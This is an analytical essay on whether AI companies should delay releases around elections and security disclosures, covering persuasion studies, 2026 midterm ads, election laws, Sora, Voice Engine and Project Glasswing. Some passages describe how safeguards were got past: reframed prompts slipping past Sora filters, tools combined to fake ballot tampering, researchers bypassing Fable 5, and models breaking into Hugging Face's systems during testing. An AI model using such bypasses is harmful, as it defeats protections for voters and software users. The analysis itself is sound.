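The strongest evidence that AI can change political opinions comes from two sets of experiments published in December 2025. They tested the effect of conversations with AI, which earlier work on deepfakes had largely left out.

Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues reported the first set in *Nature*. About two months before the 2024 US election, they had some 2,300 Americans chat with a model instructed to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their support on a 100-point scale before and after. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for video ads. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around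 10 points.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, writing in *Science*, studied what makes a model persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added very little. The models were most persuasive when their replies contained many factual claims, but the settings that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

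These are randomized experiments with large samples, so the effects are real. But the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, and a campaign has to find people willing to do that without pay. According to Bode and Groome, the Pew Research Center found in October 2026 that only 8 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about that year's election. If all of them had talked to a model campaigning for the candidate they opposed, and each had moved four points, the average shift across all adults would have been about 0.3 points on the scale. But most people who ask chatbots about politics want facts, such as the date of the election, and few ask whom to vote for.

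The 8 percent figure may understate AI's reach. Xinhua reported that in a survey by a foundation linked to American political consultants, about two in five voters had already seen election details in an AI summary above their search results. People who read such a summary may not count that as using a chatbot. They also aren't having the kind of conversation that the experiments tested.

The month-long effect is the more difficult result for a developer choosing a release date. If persuasion by chatbot fades more slowly than persuasion by television, a campaign doesn't have to wait for the last week to use it. A developer worried about such misuse would need to begin its delay earlier, and the longer delay would sacrifice more of the tool's benefits.

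### What happened in the 2026 midterms

In November 2026, Americans elected a new Congress after the first national campaign with many AI-made ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted these ads in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The group included ads that carried an AI disclaimer, ads that journalists or an ad-tracking company had identified, and ads that its own staff had flagged and then confirmed. It used the tracking company's estimates of what sponsors had paid to show each ad on television or online.

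| Date of count | AI-made ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 cycle | not given | Less than $50,000 |
| Late May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million |
| After the vote | not given | $187 million |

The October figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), which is also the source of the 2024 total. The last figure is from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), where Deck credits the journalism organization Poynter.

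Spending on AI-made ads grew sharply, but $187 million was still a small part of all political ad spending. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put the total at over $7 billion by late October, so AI-made ads accounted for less than 3 percent. The true share is higher, because Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports that the researchers could not detect every use of AI and that only 27 percent of the ads they found in October carried a disclaimer.

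The total is also a poor measure of deception, because an ad counted if AI had made any part of it, even a few seconds of two strangers shaking hands in place of stock footage. Other ads were plainly meant to mislead or ridicule. In the Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that the real Talarico never gave.

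Talarico won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that after heavy losses across the country, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads. This evidence doesn't establish that the ads failed to sway voters, as the headline claims. Republican sponsors paid for more than 80 percent of the ads in the October count, but Republicans had a bad year, so their losses don't show whether the ads worked. An ad could have gained Paxton a point in a race he lost by more than that. It could also have cost him votes, since 95 percent of likely voters in a consultants' survey called it unacceptable to fake an opponent's words. The strategists also have their own reputations and future contracts to think about. Someone would have had to show the ads in randomly chosen places to measure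 their effect, as Perry's campaign did with its own ads in 2006.

One laboratory result suggests that the fakes could have had some effect. Researchers at Utah Valley University found that deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as real media, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. But real videos may not sway opinion much either, given how little ordinary campaign messages achieve in a general election. The advantage of a deepfake is that it lets a campaign show an opponent doing something that never happened.

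Fakes may also do harm that counting ads would not measure. The election-law scholar Nathaniel Persily told Axios that the main harm was that politicians could dismiss genuine recordings as fake, rather than that fakes would dupe people. That is plausible, but if he is right, the harm depends on everybody knowing that good fakes exist. Everybody already knows this, and would still know it if one more tool were held back for eight weeks.

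### What would one more release have added?

Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested how popular AI tools handled election falsehoods. In text conversations, all six chatbots they tested consistently refused to endorse common conspiracy theories. But when asked for images and other media, every tool they tried produced convincing false content, such as a person stuffing a pile of ballots into a drop box, or a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most of the chatbots failed to recognize fakes like these as AI-generated, including ones they had made themselves.

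The researchers repeated the image tests in October, weeks before the vote. ChatGPT had improved and now answered with cartoons. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Ahmed, who worked on the tests, said it was also easy to combine tools. Runway drew someone tampering with mail but left out the ballots, and Gemini added them when the researchers asked.

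These tests measured what the tools would produce, not whether anybody used them this way or believed the results. Still, delaying a new image generator would have done little to protect an election, because so many substitutes were already on sale. The October results also show that a company can make fakes easier to produce just before an election by loosening the safeguards on an existing product. A pause on launches wouldn't prevent that unless it also covered changes to safeguards.

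The campaign ads are further evidence of this. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that AI video tools had existed for a couple of years, but campaigns were slow to adopt them because they worried about how voters would react. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study that also found campaigns wary of a backlash. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the Trump administration's own use of AI images helped make the practice seem normal. If so, the jump from under $50,000 to $187 million owed a lot to changing attitudes, and campaigns largely used tools that nobody would have delayed in September 2026. Better and cheaper tools surely helped too, and no one has separated the effects of the two causes.

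A release could matter more if it let people do something that existing tools could not. In *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (Axios, 2026), a Republican operative said that AI agents might soon phone voters and try to persuade them. Campaigns would then no longer have to wait for voters to open a chatbot, which is the main limit on the persuasion experiments. The *Science* results suggest that such a caller would not need the newest model, since training for persuasion made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The new capability would be making cheap, natural-sounding calls in large numbers, and a developer about to release the first product that made this easy would have a much better reason to consider the election date than one releasing another good image generator.

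### How laws define the period

Several governments have had to decide when an election period begins, usually in order to regulate fakes. They disagree widely.

| Place | What the rule restricts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia (2023 election) | Campaigning | Two days before the vote |
| Texas | Deceptive deepfake videos about state races | 30 days before |
| South Korea | Deepfakes in campaigning | 90 days before |
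| California (2024 law, since struck down) | Deceptive AI content about elections | 120 days before, and for some content 60 days after |
| Brazil | Deepfakes in campaign material | No fixed number of days |

The 2019 Texas law makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in jail, to publish a deepfake video meant to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result, according to KEYT. Common Dreams reports that the law did not apply to the ads against Talarico because it covers only state races and only the last 30 days before an election. Texas legislators tried to remove the 30-day limit and failed.

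Their complaint about the limit fits the spending data. Assuming the counts are comparable, sponsors had spent more than 40 percent of the $187 million by 4 September, 60 days before the vote, and almost three quarters of it by 11 October. A 30-day law would therefore have missed most of the spending even if it had covered the right races. Since most fakes appear before the last month, a short window is justified only if the last ones do the most damage.

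In December 2023, South Korea amended its election law to ban deepfakes in campaigning during the 90 days before an election, even if they are labeled. Before then, campaigns may use them with a label. California's legislators chose a longer period and extended it past election day for deepfakes about ballots and election officials, because a false story about the count can do the most damage while officials are still counting. A federal judge struck that law down in 2025 for violating freedom of speech.

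Brazil's electoral court banned all deepfakes in campaign material in 2024. For the October 2026 general election, it also issued an ordinance that set duties for certain internet companies. OpenAI published a plan for the same election, describing its safeguards and how the Brazilian authorities could report content.

More than 30 American states had some law on AI in political ads by June 2026, and most require a label, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). These laws apply to the people who make or publish an ad. They don't establish how long a developer should hold back a model, and a developer could find support in them for almost any delay between two days and half a year.

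### There is always an election somewhere

Pausing releases for even a few of these periods would take up much of the year. South Korea held local elections on 3 June 2026, Brazil voted on 4 October with a second round on 25 October, and the United States voted on 3 November. A developer that applied South Korea's 90-day period before each of those votes would have released nothing from 5 March to 3 June, or from 6 July to 3 November. That is 212 days, or 58 percent of the year, for three countries, not counting the American primaries.

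As the number of countries grows, it soon becomes nearly impossible to find a release date outside every sensitive period. If 80 elections a year fell on random dates, each with a 30-day sensitive period before it, between six and seven periods would be open on an average day, and the developer could expect about half a day a year with none. If each period lasted only two days, roughly 65 percent of days would be free. Real elections cluster in certain months, which would leave somewhat more free days, but a company with customers everywhere can wait for every election only if the sensitive periods last days rather than weeks.

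A company that delayed releases only for elections in the countries where it has the most users would usually protect large, rich countries with many fact-checkers and ignore smaller ones that may be easier to mislead. Delaying a release only in the countries holding elections would stop some local pranksters and opportunists, but a foreign propagandist could still make fakes anywhere the tool was on sale.

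## Have AI companies delayed releases because of elections?

No major AI developer appears to have announced that it would delay a model until after a particular election. The nearest cases are two OpenAI products from 2024, the video generator Sora and a voice-cloning tool called Voice Engine. OpenAI mentioned elections when it explained why the public could not yet use them, but it gave other reasons too. Much more often, companies have kept their release dates and restricted what a product will do, for example by having it refuse to generate images of candidates.

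### Why Sora took ten months

OpenAI announced Sora on 15 February 2024 and at first let only selected artists and safety testers use it, according to Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora*. OpenAI had tested its language model GPT-4 for about six months, and a Gulf News columnist estimated that the same schedule would make Sora public in August, three months before the US election. The columnist urged OpenAI to wait until after the vote, worrying that someone would fake a video of long lines in bad weather to discourage people from voting.

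Bloomberg reported that month that OpenAI had set no release schedule for Sora, partly because it did not want to take safety risks in a year with so many elections and partly because the model wasn't technically ready. Bloomberg submitted four prompts but got only two videos back because OpenAI's researchers were short of time. One video had an obvious flaw, a parrot that turned into a monkey, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is slow enough to grab a snack*.

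Mira Murati made her remark about global elections in a mid-March interview. She also said in that interview that Sora would come out "definitely this year", likely in a few months (Shivam, 2024, *Sora*). That could easily have meant July, so she was not promising to wait for the November vote.

Other obstacles, such as Sora's high running costs, were unrelated to elections. The head of YouTube had warned OpenAI about training models on YouTube videos, and Murati said she did not know whether Sora's training had included any. Later in 2024, OpenAI told CNBC that Sora was still in research "due to conversations with policymakers", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is stuck in research limbo*. Elections may well have come up in those conversations, but OpenAI did not say so.

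The best evidence about the timing is in OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), a safety document published at launch. Outside testers tried the model without its filters early in the year, but they did not get the product with filters until September. They were still testing it when Americans voted on 5 November, and they continued into December. They found gaps in the filters. For example, a request set in a hospital or a science-fiction world could get sexual content past them until OpenAI added more protections.

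That limits how much of the delay the election can explain. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched in early October, after a month of testing, the election delayed the launch by about two months. The election's effect would be larger if OpenAI scheduled the testing for September only because it had already decided not to launch before the vote. Nothing OpenAI has published rules that out. But Sora's cost and quality problems would have kept it from the public for much of the year anyway. The election was probably not the main reason for the public's ten-month wait, though it probably made OpenAI more careful and may have added weeks or a couple of months.

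The product released in December also had a filter for deceptive election content, so OpenAI evidently did not think the danger had ended with the vote. OpenAI tested the filter on about 500 artificial prompts. It caught 98 percent of the prompts it should have blocked, and about one in nine of those it did block was harmless. Real misusers can keep rewording a request until it works, so they would presumably get past the filter more often than the artificial prompts did.

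### Sora after the election

OpenAI was less cautious with Sora 2, which it released in September 2025 with a social media app for sharing the videos. New Jersey and Virginia elected governors a few weeks later. That November, the advocacy group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, according to Fortune (2025). The group wrote that OpenAI had rushed the app out ahead of competitors and shown "reckless disregard" for product safety, people's rights to their own likeness and the stability of democracy. OpenAI restricted videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after their families and an actors' union complained.

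In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing its Sora app. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the complaints about deepfakes and quotes Disney, a business partner, on OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business". The closure made the app unavailable for the last six months of the midterm campaign, longer than most proposed election delays, but there is no sign that OpenAI closed it because of the election.

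### Voice Engine

OpenAI's Voice Engine can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI built it in late 2022, began testing it privately with a few partners in late 2023, and described it publicly on 29 March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). The company wrote that the risks of imitating voices were "especially top of mind in an election year". Two months earlier, New Hampshire voters had received the calls in Joe Biden's cloned voice.

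OpenAI said that any wide release of technology like Voice Engine should come with a way to verify that the original speaker had knowingly agreed, and with a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It also wanted others to prepare, for example by having banks stop identifying customers by their voices. OpenAI left open whether it would ever offer the tool widely, and did not say it would release it once the election was over.

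The dates also suggest that the election was not the main cause. By the time the election year began, OpenAI had already kept voice cloning from the public for about a year, while using the same model in ChatGPT with voices recorded by professional actors. In June 2024, OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) described the cloning tool as "not widely available yet". The US election passed five months later, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced a general release as of December 2026, and the 2024 election can't explain why the tool is still restricted.

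Restricted access preserved some of the benefits. Doctors at a US hospital group that was a partner used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor, working from a video she had recorded for a school project. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. Patients whose doctors were not partners could not use Voice Engine.

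### What companies restricted in 2024

Most precautions for the 2024 elections applied to products that people were already using. Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from answering questions about elections and pointed users to its search engine. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that by June 2026 Gemini was answering such questions again, while a quick test of Google's ordinary search still produced no AI-written answers about elections. Many voters later reported seeing election details in AI summaries above their search results, so the restriction on search either had gaps or ended soon afterwards.

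Midjourney temporarily blocked users from generating images of Biden and Trump. OpenAI had a broader rule, with no end date, that prevented its image generator DALL·E from depicting any real person. OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Biden, Kamala Harris, JD Vance and Tim Walz in the month before the US election.

That is more than 8,000 refusals a day, so plenty of people wanted such pictures. The figure doesn't show how many wanted to deceive anyone, because a request for a birthday card with Trump on it counts the same as a request for a fake arrest photo, and a person who tried ten times presumably counts ten times. Some of the people who were refused will have got what they asked for from another image generator.

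OpenAI also barred developers from using its models to build applications for political campaigning. It said it was still learning how effective its tools might be at personalized persuasion, and that the ban would hold "until we know more". The company was withholding one use of its models until a condition was met, while it kept selling everything else. Its ban on chatbots that pose as real candidates had no such condition.

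At least one change was timed to the election. Starting on election day, ChatGPT referred people who asked about results to news organizations such as the Associated Press. About 2 million responses carried that message on election day and the day after. The message barely inconvenienced users and was useful only until the winner was known.

After the vote, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that any influence operation aimed at the US election had used its models to go viral or build a lasting audience. OpenAI could see only its own services and count only the operations it had detected. The finding fits the other reviews of that year's elections, but it doesn't show that the refusals kept the harm low.

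### A major release two months before the midterms

On 3 September 2026, two months before the US midterms, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its newest and most capable model. Businesses got it first so that they could fix security flaws, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to extend it to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". OpenAI phased the release for cybersecurity reasons, and the phases were far too short to delay wider access until after the election.

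If people took several weeks to adopt Astra, misuse could have reached full scale just before the vote. OpenAI evidently thought it could handle this risk by controlling how people used its products, and it published a long list of measures in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

One of OpenAI's rules addresses the fake voting lines that had worried the *Gulf News* columnist. When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of election interference, or one that might discourage voting, it now produces a cartoon instead of the photorealistic image it might once have produced. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) gives long voting lines as an example. In 2024, the columnist proposed keeping a video generator from the public until after the vote. The cartoon rule still lets people illustrate a joke or an argument about long lines, but makes it harder to pass the picture off as news. However,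 OpenAI announced the rule on 20 October, when early voting had already begun in many states.

OpenAI also marks the images its tools make. An invisible watermark called SynthID can survive a screenshot, while a standard called C2PA attaches more detailed information that is easier to lose. Anyone can check an image for either mark on a public website. This helps a journalist who finds a suspicious picture. But Bernard points out that, according to OpenAI's own instructions for the website, a determined person can remove the marks. A picture without them could also be a real photograph or a fake made with another tool.

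OpenAI had changed its campaigning rule since 2024. It now prohibited "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and refused political ads, but let campaigns use ChatGPT for everyday writing, planning and translation. The new rule is more useful to campaigns but harder to enforce, because a speech and a thousand versions of a fundraising email can begin with the same request. The Washington Post found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, according to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). Paying for a subscription does not break the new rule if staff use it to draft internal memos. However, Bernard noticed that OpenAI's formal policy still banned any use for political campaigning, so campaigns could not have been sure what was allowed.

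OpenAI offered makers of voting systems and state election authorities free special access to the new models so that they could look for weaknesses in election systems before attackers did. Delaying the release until after the vote would have denied them this help when they most needed it, unless OpenAI had made an exception for them.

Finally, OpenAI opened an Election Operations Center, where its teams worked together to respond to problems until all the votes were counted. *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) reported that the center would watch for rogue behavior by models as well as misuse by people. This is the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI treating the election as a sensitive period. Its staff monitored its products more closely during that time, but the company kept them on sale.

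### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic makes no image, video or audio generators, so its risks come mostly from text and from AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) sets out rules against deceptive campaigns, fake content and false information about voting. The company tested its models on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests, and they almost always responded appropriately. They did so somewhat less often, 90 and 94 percent of the time, in longer simulated conversations with someone running an influence operation.

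Before launching two of its newest models, Anthropic also tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run such an operation without human help. Both models completed more than half the tasks with safeguards removed, though Anthropic judged they would still need substantial human direction. Its latest models refused nearly everything when safeguards were in place. Tests like these could support a condition-based delay if a company said beforehand what result would stop a launch. Anthropic named no such result in its update.

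In October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported on a sample of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and roughly two in every 100,000 broke the company's election rules. These figures are less reassuring about organized users than about ordinary ones, because a skilled operator needs few conversations to do harm and will try to make them look innocent.

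The same kind of data shows that people also want more help from AI as a vote approaches. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5 percent of US conversations in the Claude app on election day were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in October. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. In judicial races and ballot measures, where voters have less information, people were much more likely to ask for help in deciding. The voice-cloning example assumed that a tool's benefits stay level while its harm rises. For a chatbot that answers voters' questions, both rise, so restricting those answers deprives voters of the most help in the weeks when a company is most tempted to impose the restriction.

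### Did anyone delay a 2026 release for a vote?

No developer appears to have publicly tied a 2026 release date to an election. In June, Bernard compared the companies' published plans, and none of them included holding back a model. Meta's election statement had no information about safeguards for its chatbot, and xAI had no clear election policy. The updates that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October covered safeguards and voter information but not release dates.

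A company could still have delayed a release because of an election without saying so. If it moved a launch from late October to mid-November and gave no reason, outsiders would not know whether the cause was the election, a software bug or a competitor's schedule. Such delays may be fairly common, but a record built from public statements would not include them.

None of the companies explained why they did not wait. One likely reason is that a model like Astra has so many uses. Delaying Sora withheld only a video tool, but delaying a company's main model for an election also withholds help with programming, research and office work, nearly all of it unrelated to voting. The few election fakes that a delay prevents would have to be very harmful to justify it.

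### Delaying the model or restricting a feature

The invented voice-cloning example shows how large this difference can be. Waiting through the eight-week election window avoided 40 units of harm and lost 16 units of benefit, a net gain of 24. Suppose the company instead releases the tool on time but, for those eight weeks, has it refuse to clone a voice without proof of the speaker's consent. If this stops 80 percent of the misuse and 10 percent of the legitimate use, it avoids 32 units of harm and loses 1.6 units of benefit, a net gain of 30.4.

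The consent check's advantage over waiting grows when misusers have substitutes. If other tools would allow 75 percent of the misuse anyway, waiting is no longer worthwhile, but the consent check still avoids 8 units of harm and loses only 1.6 units of benefit. With those substitutes available, the check is worthwhile as long as it stops more than 16 percent of the misuse.

Delaying a release works better than relying on a filter when the filter is poor and misusers have no other tool to turn to. If there are no substitutes, the filter has to stop at least 64 percent of the misuse to match the delay. A company that has not properly tested its filter may not know whether it meets that threshold. OpenAI was in roughly this position with Sora in the autumn of 2024.

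| Choice | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the whole model | All misuse of the new model, including kinds nobody foresaw | Every benefit of the model during the delay |
| Refuse pictures of real people | Fake scenes with candidates | Satire and harmless pictures |
| Draw election scenes as cartoons | Fake evidence of fraud or long lines | Realistic pictures for legitimate uses |
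| Refuse election questions | Wrong answers about voting | Right answers, when most people want them |
| Ban mass campaign messages | Cheap persuasion on a large scale | An advantage for campaigns that ignore the ban |

Refusing election questions looks like the worst of these options. At the 92 to 95 percent accuracy that Kevin Greene mostly found, refusing withholds 12 to 19 right answers for every wrong one it prevents. A wrong answer that keeps someone from voting might do enough harm to justify that, especially if the right answers are easy to find elsewhere. But a company can avoid most of this tradeoff by answering and linking to an official source, roughly as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

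A restriction works only against misuse that somebody has thought of. Sora's testers sometimes took a video that the filters had allowed and edited it, step by step, into one that no single prompt could have produced. Persuasion is even harder to restrict, because a chatbot uses the same abilities to argue for a candidate as to help a student with an essay. A delay prevents all of these kinds of misuse during the sensitive weeks, whether or not the company knows about them.

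A restriction is also harder for outsiders to check than a delay. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but a company can loosen a filter quickly without telling anyone. The Brennan Center's researchers would not have known that some safeguards had weakened if they had not repeated their tests in October. However, a restriction does not have to end the day after the vote. The company can keep it or lift it gradually, and has no delayed launch to rush.

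Developers who publish a model's weights have much less choice, because they cannot enforce restrictions on a model people have downloaded. To keep a dangerous new feature out of an election, they have to leave it out of the model or delay the release.

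## What happens when a release waits for defences rather than a date?

In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions of its text generator GPT-2. It worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November. OpenAI wanted time for research, and it hoped the public would meanwhile become a little more suspicious of what they read. It did not tie the schedule to an election or any other event.

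*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the nine months. OpenAI made agreements with four research groups to study the risks, and its staff monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organizing hate campaigns. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The staff found no clear sharing of malicious code and only a few explicit plans for misuse.

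That is fairly good evidence about amateurs but, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, much weaker evidence about governments and organized criminals, who don't plan on public forums. The researchers also thought the forum discussion came from press coverage of the February announcement. If so, OpenAI's warning itself created a small attention hazard.

Withholding GPT-2 also didn't stop others from reproducing it. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, replicated the model and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. OpenAI concluded that motivated people could reproduce its results whether or not it released them.

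By August the delay was probably protecting very little. The Cornell University group showed people the most readable fake news articles from each version of GPT-2. Readers found the second size's articles credible about 66 percent of the time. For the third size and the largest, the figure was around 75 percent, similar to that for real *New York Times* articles. Anyone could download the third size in August, so people who wanted to misuse GPT-2 gained only a slightly better tool by waiting until November for the largest.

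The nine months did produce one defense, a program that detected the largest model's writing with about 95 percent accuracy. That accuracy is less useful than it sounds when machine-written text is rare. If 100 of 10,000 comments on a website are machine-written, and the program is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds, it would catch 95 of the machine-written comments but also flag 495 written by people, or about five false alarms for every correct detection.

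Critics had called OpenAI's caution futile or a publicity stunt. The charge of futility fits the last three months of the delay better than the first six. The publicity charge is harder to judge, because a company can be worried and still enjoy the attention. OpenAI paid for research that others could use, and few people urgently needed a larger GPT-2 in 2019, so the delay did little harm. But OpenAI does not seem to have said in advance what finding would have stopped the next release, so outsiders could not tell whether it was waiting for specific conditions to be met or releasing its models when it felt ready.

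### A head start for people who fix software

In 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, software flaws that an attacker can use to break into a computer or steal data. Every major operating system and web browser had some. The sensitive period lasts until users install patches, so people can shorten it by working faster, which they can't do with an election campaign.

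On 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to a selected group of organizations in a program called Project Glasswing. Its stated reason, as Willison (2026) summarized it, was that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. More than 40 other organizations got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

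By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but a tenfold difference is large. The Firefox fixes are the best evidence that the head start helped, because Mozilla shipped them before the public could use a model like Mythos.

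On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and health care providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools. Two hundred partners are a tiny fraction of that number, but their work also protects others, because when Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits.

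### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Anthropic also used its models to find flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, and reported them privately to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) published new ones on 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
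|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of unpatched flaws tripled even though the share of patched ones doubled. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 a week. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

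The real backlog is smaller than 4,458. Anthropic passed on more than 3,000 of the reports without having an outside firm check them first, so some are mistakes. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it. But a patch protects users only once they install it, and Anthropic had tens of thousands more possible flaws that nobody had reviewed.

The volunteer maintainers were the bottleneck. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the contrast suggests that many defenders needed more staff more than they needed a better model. Holding Mythos back for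 longer would not have increased the number of volunteers.

Outsiders have questioned how much the program achieved. About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's published figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic's summary counted 421 patched flaws, but its detailed list showed only 202. Claude rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent of the same flaws. Garrity has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. But the maintainers know their own software, and their ratings are a good reason to discount Anthropic's counts of serious flaws.

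In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the program "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them in May. People who find software flaws normally keep them secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, and publishing them earlier would have helped attackers. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results are evidence against this, although a proper test would give several models the same code and the same amount of computing.

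### The wait ends before the patching does

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of this class, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted launch. It used the same underlying model as the new Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept for selected partners, but it had filters that blocked most security work.

Anthropic had been waiting for those filters. On 2 June it wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release, and it launched Fable 5 a week later. It had doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch, so they may simply have finished the work by then. Still, nobody outside the company could have predicted the launch date just from knowing that the release depended on safeguards.

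Most of the open-source flaws could still be exploited, so the filters protected the public only if no one got past them. Anthropic therefore kept the less filtered version restricted. In November its successor, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, was still available only to organizations that Anthropic had vetted. The public waited nine weeks for most of what the model could do and, after seven months, was still waiting for its full security skills.

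This split lets a company release the useful parts of a model early, but it makes it harder for defenders outside the program to get help, because a filter can't easily distinguish a company investigating a break-in from someone planning one. In July, OpenAI was testing some of its models when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused to help, so it turned to an open Chinese model.

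### The US government asks for early access

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary arrangement in which a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. Officials would use classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered.

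Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, says the 30 days come before public release. Under the order, they come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait considerably longer. The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, with volunteers from industry, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. Unlike early access for officials, the clearinghouse addresses the bottleneck that Project Glasswing ran into.

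Ten days later, on 12 June, the government issued Anthropic a binding order under export control rules to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, three days after Fable 5 became public.

The letter did not explain the government's specific concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that the cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify some vulnerabilities. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack.

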